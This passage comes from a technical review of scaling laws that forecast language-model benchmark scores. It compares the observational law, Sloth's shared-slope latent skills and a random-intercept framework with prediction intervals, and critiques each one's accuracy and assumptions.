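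The fitted curves also suggest why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. On three-digit subtraction, the curve climbs from 5% to 95% over a 12-fold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute. If a family's models are ten times apart in compute, at most two of them will fall within that range, and the scores will seem to jump. Word unscrambling takes a nearly 900-fold increase in compute for the same rise in score.

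The pooled law was more accurate than the observational law on BBH with chain of thought, and Ruan and colleagues suggest this is because averaging over many tasks removes noise from the scores. It was also more accurate on three-digit subtraction under the original cutoff, where it was off by 5 points and the observational law by 18. Both laws predicted poorly on writing English words in phonetic symbols, where the observational law was off by 31 points and the pooled law by 65. The paper's explanation is that the standard benchmarks may not cover that skill.

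The error on three-digit subtraction also depended on the number of components. It was 60 points with one or two components, worse than the pooled law's 27, but 13 with three and 22 with four. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it worked best across most of their experiments, so the errors in the table may be slightly too low.

They published their fitted coefficients in May 2024 and that September ran a stronger test on 20 models that hadn't existed at the time of publication, including Llama 3.1 405B. In the updated results, the observational law's errors on the four emergent tasks were between 6 and 11 points, compared with 11 to 35 for the pooled law. Its error on GSM8K without reasoning rose from 3 points to 5, but was still below the pooled law's 9.

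All of these comparisons give the observational law more information, because it uses the held-out model's scores on seven or eight other benchmarks, while the pooled law uses only the model's compute. The main tests also left out the shared-slope law. The results therefore show that a model's other scores predict a new score better than its compute does, but they don't show that capability would predict it better than a stronger compute-based law would.

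### Agents and prompting methods

Because the law takes scores as its input, it also works for models whose developers keep their training compute secret. Ruan and colleagues used it to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. They took scores from two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each. The remaining models were GPT-3.5 or weaker on the agent tasks, and all of these models had been trained to follow instructions.

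On AgentBench, the error for the held-out models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, was 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was held out, it was 6 points. There was no baseline because the pooled law can't be applied without compute figures. These results are promising, but each test held out only one or two models. When the top 20% of models on AgentBench were held out instead, the error rose to about 8 points and the forecasts were too low.

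HumanEval had the largest weight on both collections, and the paper concludes that programming ability drives performance as an agent. The weights only show that the two are correlated, so a developer couldn't infer from them that extra training on code would make a better agent.

The same method can predict whether a prompting technique will become more useful as models improve. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without chain of thought and another to scores with it. For a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, the curves give 7% without chain of thought and 19% with it, a gain of 12 points. At 10²⁴ FLOPs they give 18% and 64%, a gain of 46 points. Self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, adds only 4 points at the lower compute and 11 at the higher.

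This kind of study still requires running the new task on dozens of models. To reduce that number, Ruan and colleagues chose whole model families whose capabilities best represented the full set. On GSM8K with chain of thought, the error was 11 points with 12 models chosen this way, 7 points with all 47 models, and 23 points with 12 models picked at random.

### The target model must already exist

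The law's main limit is that it predicts a model's score on a new task from its scores on standard benchmarks, so the model must already be trained. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies mainly to questions that arise after pretraining and doesn't carry over directly to planning a training run. For example, a developer can use it to predict how GPT-4 will do on a new agent test, but not how a 70-billion-parameter model will score before anyone has trained it.

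The first equation predicts capability from compute, but it requires θ_f and ν_f for the family in question. Estimating them takes at least two of that family's models, preferably more, which brings back the shortage of data that the method was meant to avoid. Maia Polo and colleagues later adapted the approach to untrained models by letting families share more of these coefficients.

The forecast also depends on the quality of the benchmark scores. If a model's training data contained some of the test questions, its scores overstate its capability, and the law has no correction for this. Later work has criticised the method for ignoring measurement error in the components.

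More recent studies, including the one by Krajewski and colleagues, have returned to using compute as the input. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does too, but it still relies on models that other people trained, using about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones.

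## Sloth: shared slopes for latent skills

Maia Polo and colleagues kept the observational law's idea that a few capabilities drive many scores, but calculated those capabilities from the model's family, its size and its number of training tokens, all of which a developer knows before training. They presented the method in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and called it Sloth, which is how they pronounce SSLaws, short for "skills scaling laws".

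### From size and tokens to skills

A latent skill is an ability that no benchmark measures directly, but that we can infer because several benchmarks' scores rise and fall together. For a model from family f with s parameters and t training tokens, Sloth sets the level of skill k to

θ_k = α_fk + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 log s · log t.

The three slopes belong to the skill and are the same for every family. Only the intercept α_fk differs between families.

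The formula comes from economics, where it describes how much a firm produces from inputs such as labour and capital. An efficiency term accounts for differences in output between firms with the same inputs. In Sloth, the firms are model families, the inputs are parameters and tokens, and the output is skill.

A benchmark's score then depends on a weighted sum of the d skills:

η_j = λ_j1 θ_1 + … + λ_jd θ_d + b_j

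score_j = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) · σ(η_j).

The weights λ, called loadings, show how strongly benchmark j depends on each skill. The offset b_j reflects how hard the benchmark is, and γ_j is its floor. All of these are the same for every family.

Sloth uses far fewer skills than benchmarks, so a family's intercepts on different benchmarks are not independent. A family with a high reasoning intercept gets a higher forecast on every benchmark that loads on reasoning. If each benchmark had its own skill, Sloth would be a shared-slope law with size and tokens entered separately. Families share slopes in Sloth, whereas in the observational law of Ruan and colleagues each family has its own slope from compute to capability.

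As in the shared-slope law, the family intercept accounts for data quality, post-training and the rest of the training recipe. This matters on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as including a given keyword. A base model and its instruction-tuned version have almost the same training compute, so the pooled law predicts nearly the same score for both. In the experiments described below, the pooled law's error on IFEval was 9.4 points, and a separate intercept for each family reduced it to 5.1.

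An intercept can only account for differences that apply to the whole family. If a developer cleans up the training data for the large model alone, the intercept fitted on the small model won't include the improvement, and the forecast for the large model will be too low.

Maia Polo and colleagues also tried replacing the sigmoid with a curve learned separately for each benchmark, using a small neural network with two hidden layers. The network's weights can't be negative, so the predicted score never falls as skill rises, and a final sigmoid keeps the output between 0 and 1. A learned curve can flatten earlier than the standard sigmoid, which helped with the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 model, whose family levels off on ARC and HellaSwag.

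### Why one small model is enough

Forecasting a new family's scores requires estimating only its d intercepts, because the slopes, loadings and offsets come from the fit to other families. If d is three, one small model tested on twelve benchmarks gives twelve scores from which to estimate three intercepts. One model is also enough to fit the shared-slope law, but that law has twelve intercepts to estimate from the same twelve scores, so the random error in each score carries over fully into the forecast.

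To illustrate the difference, suppose three benchmarks have no floor and depend on one skill, which rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in parameters with the number of tokens fixed. A new family has a model with 7 billion parameters, and we want to forecast the scores of one with 70 billion.

| Benchmark | Loading | Offset | Score at 7B | Shared-slope forecast | Sloth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
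| X | 1.0 | 0 | 54% | 76% | 73% |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 69% | 79% | 79% |
| Z | 2.0 | −0.5 | 36% | 81% | 82% |

X's score has a logit of 0.16, so on its own it implies a skill level of 0.16. Y's score implies 0.00 and Z's implies −0.04. A least-squares fit to all three logits gives a skill level of 0.00, with Z counting the most because its score is the most sensitive to skill. Adding 1 for the larger size and putting the result into the formula gives Sloth's forecasts. The shared-slope law instead adds 1 to X's own logit of 0.16, which gives 76%.

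If the small model got 54% on X by luck, 73% is the better forecast. But the family may be good at X, perhaps because its training data contained similar questions. In that case 76% is better, and Sloth can't account for this advantage because it has no parameter for a family's skill at X alone. Whether Sloth beats the shared-slope law in practice depends on which case is more common.

Sharing skills also reduces the number of parameters. With 12 benchmarks, 3 skills and f families, Sloth has 12 × 5 parameters for the benchmarks (three loadings, an offset and a floor for each) and 3 × (f + 3) for the skills, a total of 69 + 3f. The shared-slope law has 36 + 12f, by the count that includes a fitted floor and an offset. Entering size and tokens separately on each benchmark takes 60 + 12f. (The paper prints 50 + 12f, but its own formula, 12 × (f + 5), gives 60.)

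| Number of families | Sloth | Shared-slope law | Separate size and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 84 | 108 |
| 30 | 159 | 396 | 420 |
| 53 | 228 | 672 | 696 |

Sloth has fewer parameters when there are four or more families, and each additional family adds 3 parameters instead of 12. These counts exclude the neural networks' weights, so they apply to the version with a plain sigmoid.

### Fitting the model

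All the parameters must be fitted together, because a skill level can't be interpreted without the loadings. Maia Polo and colleagues minimise the Huber loss summed over all models and benchmarks, again with the boundary δ at 0.01. They use Adam, a standard algorithm that improves the parameters in many small steps, and shrink the steps as the fit proceeds. The fit runs on an ordinary laptop.

The algorithm may miss the best solution. Because the formula multiplies unknown loadings by unknown skills, the loss can have several local minima, and the one the algorithm reaches depends on where it starts. The paper recommends running the fit from several starting points so that researchers can keep the one with the lowest loss.

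Even a perfect fit doesn't fully determine the parameters. If we double every skill level and halve every loading, all the predictions stay the same, so we can't tell the two versions apart with any amount of data. The predictions also stay the same if we replace two skills with their sum and difference and adjust the loadings to match.

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is the only ambiguity. Any two sets of parameters that give the same predictions must have the same offsets, and each skill in one set must be a weighted mix of the skills in the other. If the skills must also be uncorrelated with equal variance, the two sets can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the axes.

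The proof assumes known floors and a fixed curve such as the sigmoid, so it doesn't cover the learned curves. It also assumes that the skills have zero mean and a fixed covariance, that none of them is redundant, and that the data can separate the coefficients, which requires at least three more models than families.

To choose among the equivalent versions, the researchers rotate the axes so that each benchmark depends on as few skills as possible, then rescale each skill to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rotation changes how we interpret the skills but doesn't affect the forecasts.

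### Forecasting from the smallest model

The main experiment used six benchmarks from each of the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Scores were available for 28 model families on the first version and 17 on the second. For each test family, Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the laws to the other families plus the test family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of its larger models. When they tested a base family, they removed its instruction-tuned counterpart from the data, and vice versa, because the large models' scores in one family would reveal much about those in the other.

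Besides the pooled and shared-slope laws, they compared Sloth with two other baselines. One was Sloth with the learned curves but without shared skills, so that every benchmark had its own intercepts and slopes for size and tokens. The other was an adaptation of the observational law to models that don't exist yet:

1. Run a principal component analysis on the scores in the training data and keep the first d components.
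2. For each component, fit a straight line in log C, with one slope for all families and an intercept for each.
3. Use the lines to predict the components of the untrained model.
4. Multiply the predicted components by their weights to turn them back into benchmark scores.

The next table gives the mean absolute errors that Maia Polo and colleagues report, in percentage points, averaged over the test families and the six benchmarks.

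| Method | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled law | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Shared-slope law | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Separate size and tokens, learned curve | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Two components predicted from compute | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Sloth, sigmoid, 3 skills | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Sloth, learned curve, 1 skill | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Sloth, learned curve, 2 skills | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Sloth, learned curve, 3 skills | 4.2 | 3.5 |
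| Sloth, learned curve, 4 skills | 4.1 | 3.3 |

With a learned curve and at least two skills, Sloth had a lower average error than every baseline on both leaderboards. It also had the lowest error as a percentage of the actual score. The best number of skills was four on the first leaderboard and two on the second. A forecaster couldn't have known this in advance, but any choice from two to four would have beaten the shared-slope law.

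Sloth beats the pooled law by a wide margin but the shared-slope law by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. Most of the gain over the pooled law therefore comes from giving each family its own intercept, which doesn't require latent skills.

The learned curve also accounts for much of Sloth's success. With a plain sigmoid, Sloth did worse than the shared-slope law on the first leaderboard for every number of skills. On the second, it did slightly better with two skills (3.6 points), the same with three and worse with four. Sharing skills seems to help when the curve is learned, since the version with learned curves but no shared skills had errors of 4.4 and 4.1 points.

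The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems in a competition maths dataset, and MuSR tests multistep reasoning about short stories.

| Benchmark | Pooled law | Shared-slope law | Sloth (3 skills, learned curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| ARC | 6.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| HellaSwag | 7.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Winogrande | 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
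| TruthfulQA | 6.4 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 12.4 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| IFEval | 9.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| BBH | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| GPQA | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| MuSR | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| MMLU-PRO | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

Sloth was more accurate than the shared-slope law on eight of the twelve benchmarks, but less accurate on both maths tests. Its lower average error on the first leaderboard comes entirely from TruthfulQA, without which both laws have an average error of 4.1 points. The case for Sloth is stronger on the second leaderboard, where the version with two skills matched or beat the shared-slope law on all six benchmarks.

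TruthfulQA and MuSR are also the two benchmarks where the shared-slope law did worse than the pooled law. Giving each family its own intercept made the forecasts worse there, as we'd expect if the smallest model's score is a poor guide to the rest of its family.

The components predicted from compute did badly, but this isn't a fair test of the observational law. Ruan and colleagues put their components through a sigmoid to get a score, whereas the adaptation uses a weighted sum, so each of its forecasts is a straight line in log C. On GSM8K, where scores rise steeply, the adaptation's error was 12 to 14 points, compared with 5.7 for the shared-slope law. Maia Polo and colleagues note that the adaptation's curves are often too flat and underestimate the larger models' scores.

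Results also varied between families. On the first leaderboard, Sloth with three skills had an average error of 4.7 points for Alibaba's Qwen2, compared with 8.7 for the shared-slope law. For Yi-1.5, Sloth's error was 1.7 and the shared-slope law's was 2.3. Sloth was worse for DeepSeek Coder, a family specialised in programming, at 9.5 points compared with 6.9. The version without shared skills had an error of only 6.7 for that family, so the likely cause is that three general skills can't represent a specialised family's strengths and weaknesses.

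*Skilling laws*, a December 2024 workshop paper by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, reported an earlier result for the case that opened this report, predicting a 70-billion-parameter model from a smaller one in its family. Its predictions for larger models such as Llama 3 70B were off by an average of 3.5 points across both leaderboards. That would be accurate enough for many decisions about whether to scale up, although the errors on some of the twelve benchmarks could be much larger than the average.

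Sloth's small lead over the shared-slope law may not be reliable. In a later comparison by Cai and colleagues, that law slightly outperformed a newer method whose errors were comparable to Sloth's.

### When two small models are available

Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the experiment, including the two smallest models of each test family in the data. They gave every compute-based baseline a separate slope for each family, which turned the shared-slope law into the family-specific one, but kept Sloth's slopes shared. The next table shows the average errors for five families on the first leaderboard.

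| Family | Family-specific law | Sloth (2 skills, learned curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 20.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2 | 18.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

Sloth's variants also had the lowest average errors across all families and benchmarks, but the number of skills mattered for some families. With three skills instead of two, the error for DeepSeek Coder was 11.4 points, higher than the family-specific law's.

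Yi-1.5 shows why a separate slope is risky. The family's models have 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters and were all trained on the same amount of data. The two small models differ in size by a factor of 1.5, but the forecast extends a further factor of 3.8, which is 3.3 times as far on a logarithmic scale. In the middle of the curve, where the sigmoid is nearly straight, an error of one point in the gap between the two small models' scores therefore becomes an error of about three points at 34 billion parameters.

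When the 6-billion-parameter model was the only Yi-1.5 model in the data, the shared-slope law's average error for the family was 2.3 points. Adding the 9-billion model and estimating a separate slope for the family gave an error of 6.5 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 9-billion model was one of the targets in the first case, but they suggest that adding a second model can increase the error if we use it to estimate a slope.

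The experiment didn't include the obvious alternative of keeping the shared slope and using the second model to improve the intercept. It confirms Ruan and colleagues' finding that family-specific slopes fit poorly on so little data, but it doesn't show whether Sloth beats the shared-slope law when two small models are available.

### Dropping the family intercept

Sloth can also use one intercept per skill for all families. Like the pooled law, this version needs no models from the new family, but it still treats size and tokens as separate inputs. Maia Polo and colleagues picked out five benchmarks where this version did well. They fitted these laws to both leaderboards at once, so the errors differ from those above.

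| Benchmark | Pooled law | Sloth, shared intercept | Full Sloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| BBH | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| GPQA | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The shared-intercept version matched the full model on GPQA and came within half a point of it on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. On BBH and MATH Level 5, it beat the pooled law but did much worse than the full model. These are the more favourable of the twelve benchmarks, and the researchers chose the best number of skills for each version after the fact.

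A shared intercept predicts poorly for families with unusual training recipes. On the first leaderboard, with three skills, the average error for Code Llama, Meta's programming models, was 14.4 points with a shared intercept and 5.3 with a separate one. For Yi-1.5, the error fell from 6.1 points with a shared intercept to 1.7 with a separate one. A developer with an ordinary recipe might get a usable forecast from the shared intercept, but testing even one small model takes little compute and helps show how ordinary the recipe is.

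### Interpreting the skills

To interpret the skills, Maia Polo and colleagues used the sigmoid version with three skills, fitted to families with scores on both leaderboards. They named the skills after the benchmarks with the highest loadings. The table shows half of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.43 | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| MATH Level 5 | 3.42 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
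| MMLU | 1.71 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| HellaSwag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Winogrande | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| IFEval | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The name "instruction following" is the easiest to defend. IFEval depends almost entirely on that skill, and instruction tuning raised the skill sharply in every model family the researchers plotted. Tuning had mixed effects on reasoning and no clear effect on knowledge.

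"Knowledge" is a weaker label. MMLU is largely a test of factual knowledge, yet its loading on that skill is only 0.11. Winogrande, one of the three benchmarks the name is based on, loads slightly more on reasoning than on knowledge. The researchers say the names are subjective. With four skills instead of three, the pattern for instruction following changes and no skill corresponds clearly to knowledge.

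The slopes suggest that reasoning depends mainly on model size and only slightly on the number of training tokens, while knowledge depends strongly on both. If so, the best way to divide a compute budget between size and tokens depends on which skill the developer wants.

Maia Polo and colleagues work this out by fixing C = 6st. Writing u for log s and L for log(C/6), log t is L − u, and the skill becomes a quadratic function of u:

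θ = α + β₁u + β₂(L − u) + β₃u(L − u).

If β₃ is positive, the skill is highest at u = L/2 + (β₁ − β₂)/(2β₃). Because L is halved, parameters and tokens should both grow with the square root of compute, which matches the 2022 Chinchilla study's rule that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. The difference between β₁ and β₂ determines whether the model should be larger or see more data at any given budget.

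The researchers restricted the answer to model sizes and token counts within the range of their data, and this restriction determined most of the results.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Best for reasoning | Best for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.93B parameters, 0.18T tokens | 0.16B parameters, 1.04T tokens |
| 3.3 × 10²² | 31B parameters, 0.18T tokens | 0.37B parameters, 15T tokens |
| 1.9 × 10²³ | 72B parameters, 0.45T tokens | 2.15B parameters, 15T tokens |

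In every row, either the model size or the number of tokens is at the edge of the allowed range. At 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the best model for reasoning would be trained on about 6 tokens per parameter, and the best one for knowledge on about 40,000. The general direction may be right, but I would not plan a training run around such extreme ratios, since nobody trained the recommended models to check them.

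### Tasks outside the leaderboards

Sloth can also forecast how a model that hasn't been trained yet will score on a task outside the original fit. It predicts the model's skills from its size, number of training tokens and family, then converts those skills into a score using a sigmoid fitted to existing models. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by leaving Llama 3 70B and its instruction-tuned version out of the data and predicting their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

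Sloth describes the accuracy of its HumanEval forecast for the 70-billion-parameter model as decent. Reasoning had a weight of 1.35 in the HumanEval curve, and the other two skills each had a weight of at most 0.22. The result is encouraging because a developer could have made this forecast before training the model, but it covers only two versions of that model.

They also predicted the instruction-tuned model's score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, where both reasoning and knowledge mattered. Only 15 models had EQ-Bench scores, including the one they held out. For AgentBench, the collection of agent tasks, they had to drop the family intercepts to avoid overfitting.

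Sloth is less useful once the large model exists. When the researchers included the 70-billion-parameter models' leaderboard scores, Sloth and the observational law predicted performance on HumanEval and EQ-Bench about equally well.

In the February 2025 version of the paper, Maia Polo and colleagues used the predicted skills to forecast how much a model gains from trying each problem many times. They estimated the chance p that the model solves a given MATH problem in one attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging this over the problems gives the expected share solved. They fitted these estimates on seven models and reported accurate forecasts for three larger ones, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Pythia 12B.

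### Limits

Sloth usually needs at least one model from the family of interest, which is the main limitation that Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge. A developer with a completely new recipe has to train a small model first or rely on the less accurate shared intercept.

The Sloth paper also warns that the learned curves fit existing data very well but may not extrapolate to a model very different from those in the fit. This is a serious weakness for a forecasting method, because Sloth needed the learned curves to beat the shared-slope law on the first leaderboard. The sigmoid version is safer to extrapolate and easier to interpret, but its average errors were no lower than those of the simpler shared-slope law.

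The paper gives no error bars because, the researchers explain, leaderboard models aren't independent of one another, so the usual calculation doesn't apply. They publish the errors for each family instead. Sloth also predicts a single score with no range, so a developer can't tell from the forecast whether the error will be closer to the 1.7 points for Yi-1.5 or the 9.5 points for DeepSeek Coder.

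## Treating family differences as random

Sloth estimates a separate set of intercepts for each model family and predicts a single score. The framework that Cai and colleagues published in December 2025 instead treats the families in the data as a sample from a larger population, and it gives an interval for each forecast.

### A distribution instead of free intercepts

The expected score μ comes from the same formula as in Sloth's sigmoid version. The new framework adds two assumptions, one about the family intercepts α_f and one about the scores:

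α_f ~ Normal(0, Σ)

score ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ).

The first line means that the intercepts of all families come from one normal distribution. Each skill's intercepts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Σ contains the correlations between skills. Statisticians use the term "random effects" for such intercepts and "fixed effects" for intercepts that are free to take any value.

Given the slopes and loadings, a free intercept depends only on the family's own scores, while a random intercept also depends on how much families usually differ. Suppose there is one skill, and a new family's small model has scores that imply an intercept of 1.2, with a standard error of 0.5. Sloth would use 1.2. The best estimate under the normal distribution is 1.2 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.96. If a second, equally noisy model also implied 1.2, the estimate would rise to 1.07. A family with no tested models would get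 0, the population average.

Treating family differences as random is a compromise between the pooled law, which leaves them out, and the shared-slope law, which uses each family's scores without adjustment. Pulling each family's estimate towards the average reduces the effect of chance in small models' scores, but it also underrates a family that really is exceptional.

Random intercepts also reduce the number of parameters. Cai and colleagues combined both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave them 285 models from 170 families. With four skills, a free intercept for each family and skill would add 680 parameters. The new framework uses only six correlations to describe how the intercepts vary, and it has 78 parameters in total, however many families there are.

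The second assumption describes how widely scores scatter around the curve. The beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and its variance around the expected score μ is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), so a higher φ means less scatter. If φ is 50, the standard deviation is 6.9 points around an expected score of 60% and 3.1 points around 95%. Each benchmark has its own φ, so a noisy benchmark has less influence on the estimated skills.

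### Anchor benchmarks

As the Sloth section explained, we can mix the latent skills and adjust the loadings without changing any prediction. Maia Polo and colleagues deal with this by rotating the skills after the fit. Cai and colleagues instead choose one anchor benchmark for each skill before the fit, and set the anchor's loadings on the other skills to zero. Their anchors are MATH, IFEval, HellaSwag and BBH, so the first skill is by definition whatever MATH measures. The other eight benchmarks can depend on all four skills.

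The resulting loadings are mostly plausible. GSM8K and MMLU depend strongly on the MATH skill, and ARC and Winogrande on the HellaSwag skill. Two other sets of anchors gave similar patterns.

They chose four skills with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion was lowest with six skills, but three of those six were strongly correlated, and four skills scored almost as well.

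The estimated slopes for maths contradict Sloth's. In Sloth, the reasoning skill, which had its highest loadings on the two maths benchmarks, depended mainly on model size and only slightly on training tokens. In the new framework, the maths skill has a slope of 0.77 on log tokens and 0.43 on log parameters, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.05. For a fixed compute budget, Sloth favoured large models trained on few tokens for reasoning, whereas the new framework's best model for maths at 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs has 0.18 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens.

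Random intercepts may explain part of this reversal. They let the fit use differences between families to estimate the effect of tokens, whereas free intercepts would absorb those differences. This provides far more data, but the estimate is reliable only if a family's intercept is unrelated to its token count, as the framework assumes. If developers with better recipes also tend to train on more tokens, the slope on tokens will include some of the benefit of those recipes, as it can in the pooled law.

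### What the consistency theorem requires

Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates of the shared parameters (slopes, loadings, offsets, scatter and correlations) converge to the true values as the number of families grows. A second theorem shows that the errors become approximately normally distributed and shrink with the square root of the number of families, so four times as many families would halve them. Cai and colleagues can therefore give standard errors for their slopes.

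The families don't have to be large. A single family's intercept can remain uncertain no matter how many other families there are, because the theorem covers only the parameters that the families share. The proof also assumes that the model is correct, that only one set of parameters fits the distribution of scores, and that the families are independent.

The last of these assumptions is doubtful for leaderboard data. The 170 families include seven called calme-2.1-qwen2 to calme-2.7-qwen2, whose names suggest they are all fine-tuned versions of Qwen2. Many others are variants of Llama 3 or Gemma 2. These all count as separate families, but those with the same base model share most of their training, so the effective number of families is well below 170 and the standard errors are probably too small.

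The model treats each family's intercepts as random, so fitting it requires averaging over all their possible values. The algorithm approximates that average with 10,000 random draws and improves the parameters over 20,000 steps. Cai and colleagues ran it from five random starting points for each setting they tried and kept the fit with the highest likelihood.

The theory was tested on simulated data with 100 to 200 families and two skills, where the true parameters were known. A correct 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of simulations. The intervals for the slopes contained it in 91% to 100% of 200 simulations, but those for some loadings and offsets contained it much less often. For one offset, the intervals contained the true value in 90% of simulations with 100 families, 73% with 150 and 53% with 200.

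Coverage should improve with more families, so this decline is a warning sign. The paper suggests that the more complex settings are harder to compute. A small persistent error in the fit would produce this pattern, because adding families narrows the intervals without reducing the error. The slopes are more trustworthy than the loadings and offsets, but forecasts depend on all three.

### Building a prediction interval

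Suppose we have scores for Qwen2's smaller models and want a 95% interval for the 72-billion-parameter model's MMLU score. The method simulates many possible scores:

1. Draw a set of shared parameters from the normal distribution given by the second theorem.
2. Draw an intercept for the family from the range of values consistent with its small models' scores.
3. Put the large model's size and token count into the formula to get an expected score.
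4. Draw a score from the beta distribution around that expected score.

The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the scores simulated over many repetitions. It includes uncertainty about the curve, the family and how much an individual score will differ from its expected value.

Cai and colleagues tried this on models including Qwen2 72B, Llama 3 70B, Yi-1.5 34B, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2 9B, some in both base and instruction-tuned versions. For each test, they left out the target model and any related models of the same size, but kept the family's smaller models. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score.

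This is encouraging, but intervals can achieve it just by being wide. Most were fairly narrow, except on GPQA and MuSR, where scores don't rise consistently with model size. A developer could tell from those wide intervals that the forecast is of little use, but couldn't tell this from Sloth's single number.

Most of the intervals' width came from the beta distribution's scatter and little from uncertainty about the parameters, so adding more families to the fit would hardly narrow them. Cai and colleagues had more success when they let each benchmark's scatter depend on model size and training tokens, which narrowed some intervals and widened others.

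### The simple law wins on average

Cai and colleagues also compared the accuracy of their forecasts with that of earlier laws. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for all twelve benchmarks together and for five of them.

| Method | All | MATH | IFEval | BBH | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled law | 14.2 | 7.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| Pooled, separate size and tokens | 11.0 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 12.9 |
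| Shared-slope law | 4.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Shared-slope, separate size and tokens | 6.1 | 10.6 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Sloth, learned curve, 3 skills | 5.9 | 9.8 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Sloth, sigmoid, 5 skills | 7.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Random intercepts, 2 skills | 7.9 | 4.4 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Random intercepts, 4 skills | 7.1 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

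The shared-slope law had the lowest average error, although it has no latent skills and treats compute as a single number. Cai and colleagues say their new framework "slightly underperforms" it, but the framework's average error was 7.1 points, almost 50% higher than the shared-slope law's 4.8. They argue that their framework is easier to interpret, and it also gives intervals, but neither advantage makes its central forecast more accurate.

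Of all the methods tested, the shared-slope law had the lowest error only on IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Sloth with three skills and a learned curve was more accurate than the shared-slope law on BBH, MMLU, MMLU-PRO, ARC and HellaSwag. The new framework's clearest success was on MATH, where it beat the shared-slope law with any number of skills from two to five. With four skills, the number Cai and colleagues chose for their main analysis, it beat that law only on MATH.

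Sloth's results depended heavily on the number of skills. With a learned curve, its average error was 5.9 points with three skills but 11.7 with two, mainly because the two-skill version was off by 38.5 points on MATH. In the earlier experiments by Maia Polo and colleagues, two skills had worked best on the second leaderboard, so a forecaster who relied on that result would have done badly here.

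The difference between the shared-slope law and the best version of Sloth is small given the limited data. The paper gives standard errors of 0.5 points for the shared-slope law's average and 0.8 for Sloth's. Its text lists only ten test models (a chart shows eleven), and several come from the same developer.

### How did the test families get their intercepts?

Cai and colleagues don't make clear how they estimated the shared-slope law's intercept for Llama 3 or Qwen2 in this comparison. In the interval test, the data included the family's smaller models, so the method could estimate an intercept from them. For the comparison, they say they fitted a single law while excluding the test models "and their corresponding LLM families", which, taken literally, leaves no data for estimating that intercept.

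The errors suggest that the methods did use some data from those families. The test models include four pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, such as Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 70B Instruct. Both models in a pair have the same size and token count, so without family data every law would predict the same score for both. But the two models in such a pair score very differently on IFEval. Family intercepts reduced the pooled law's error on IFEval from 19.7 points to 6.4, which would be hard to achieve without scores from those families.

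Cai and colleagues may have fitted the slopes on other families and then used the smaller models to set each test family's intercept. Or "families" here may mean only related models of the same size, as in the interval test. The paper doesn't specify which, or how many small models each method could use. Until that is clear, the table is weak evidence for how well any of these laws would forecast from a single small model.

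The pooled law's errors of 22.7 points on GPQA and 25.6 on MuSR also look too high. Maia Polo and colleagues reported errors of 2.6 and 2.8 in their experiments. The two experiments used different test models and fitting data, but scores on these benchmarks vary so little that errors nine times as large suggest a poor fit. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much family intercepts help. The shared-slope law's lead over the newer methods doesn't depend on the pooled law's result.

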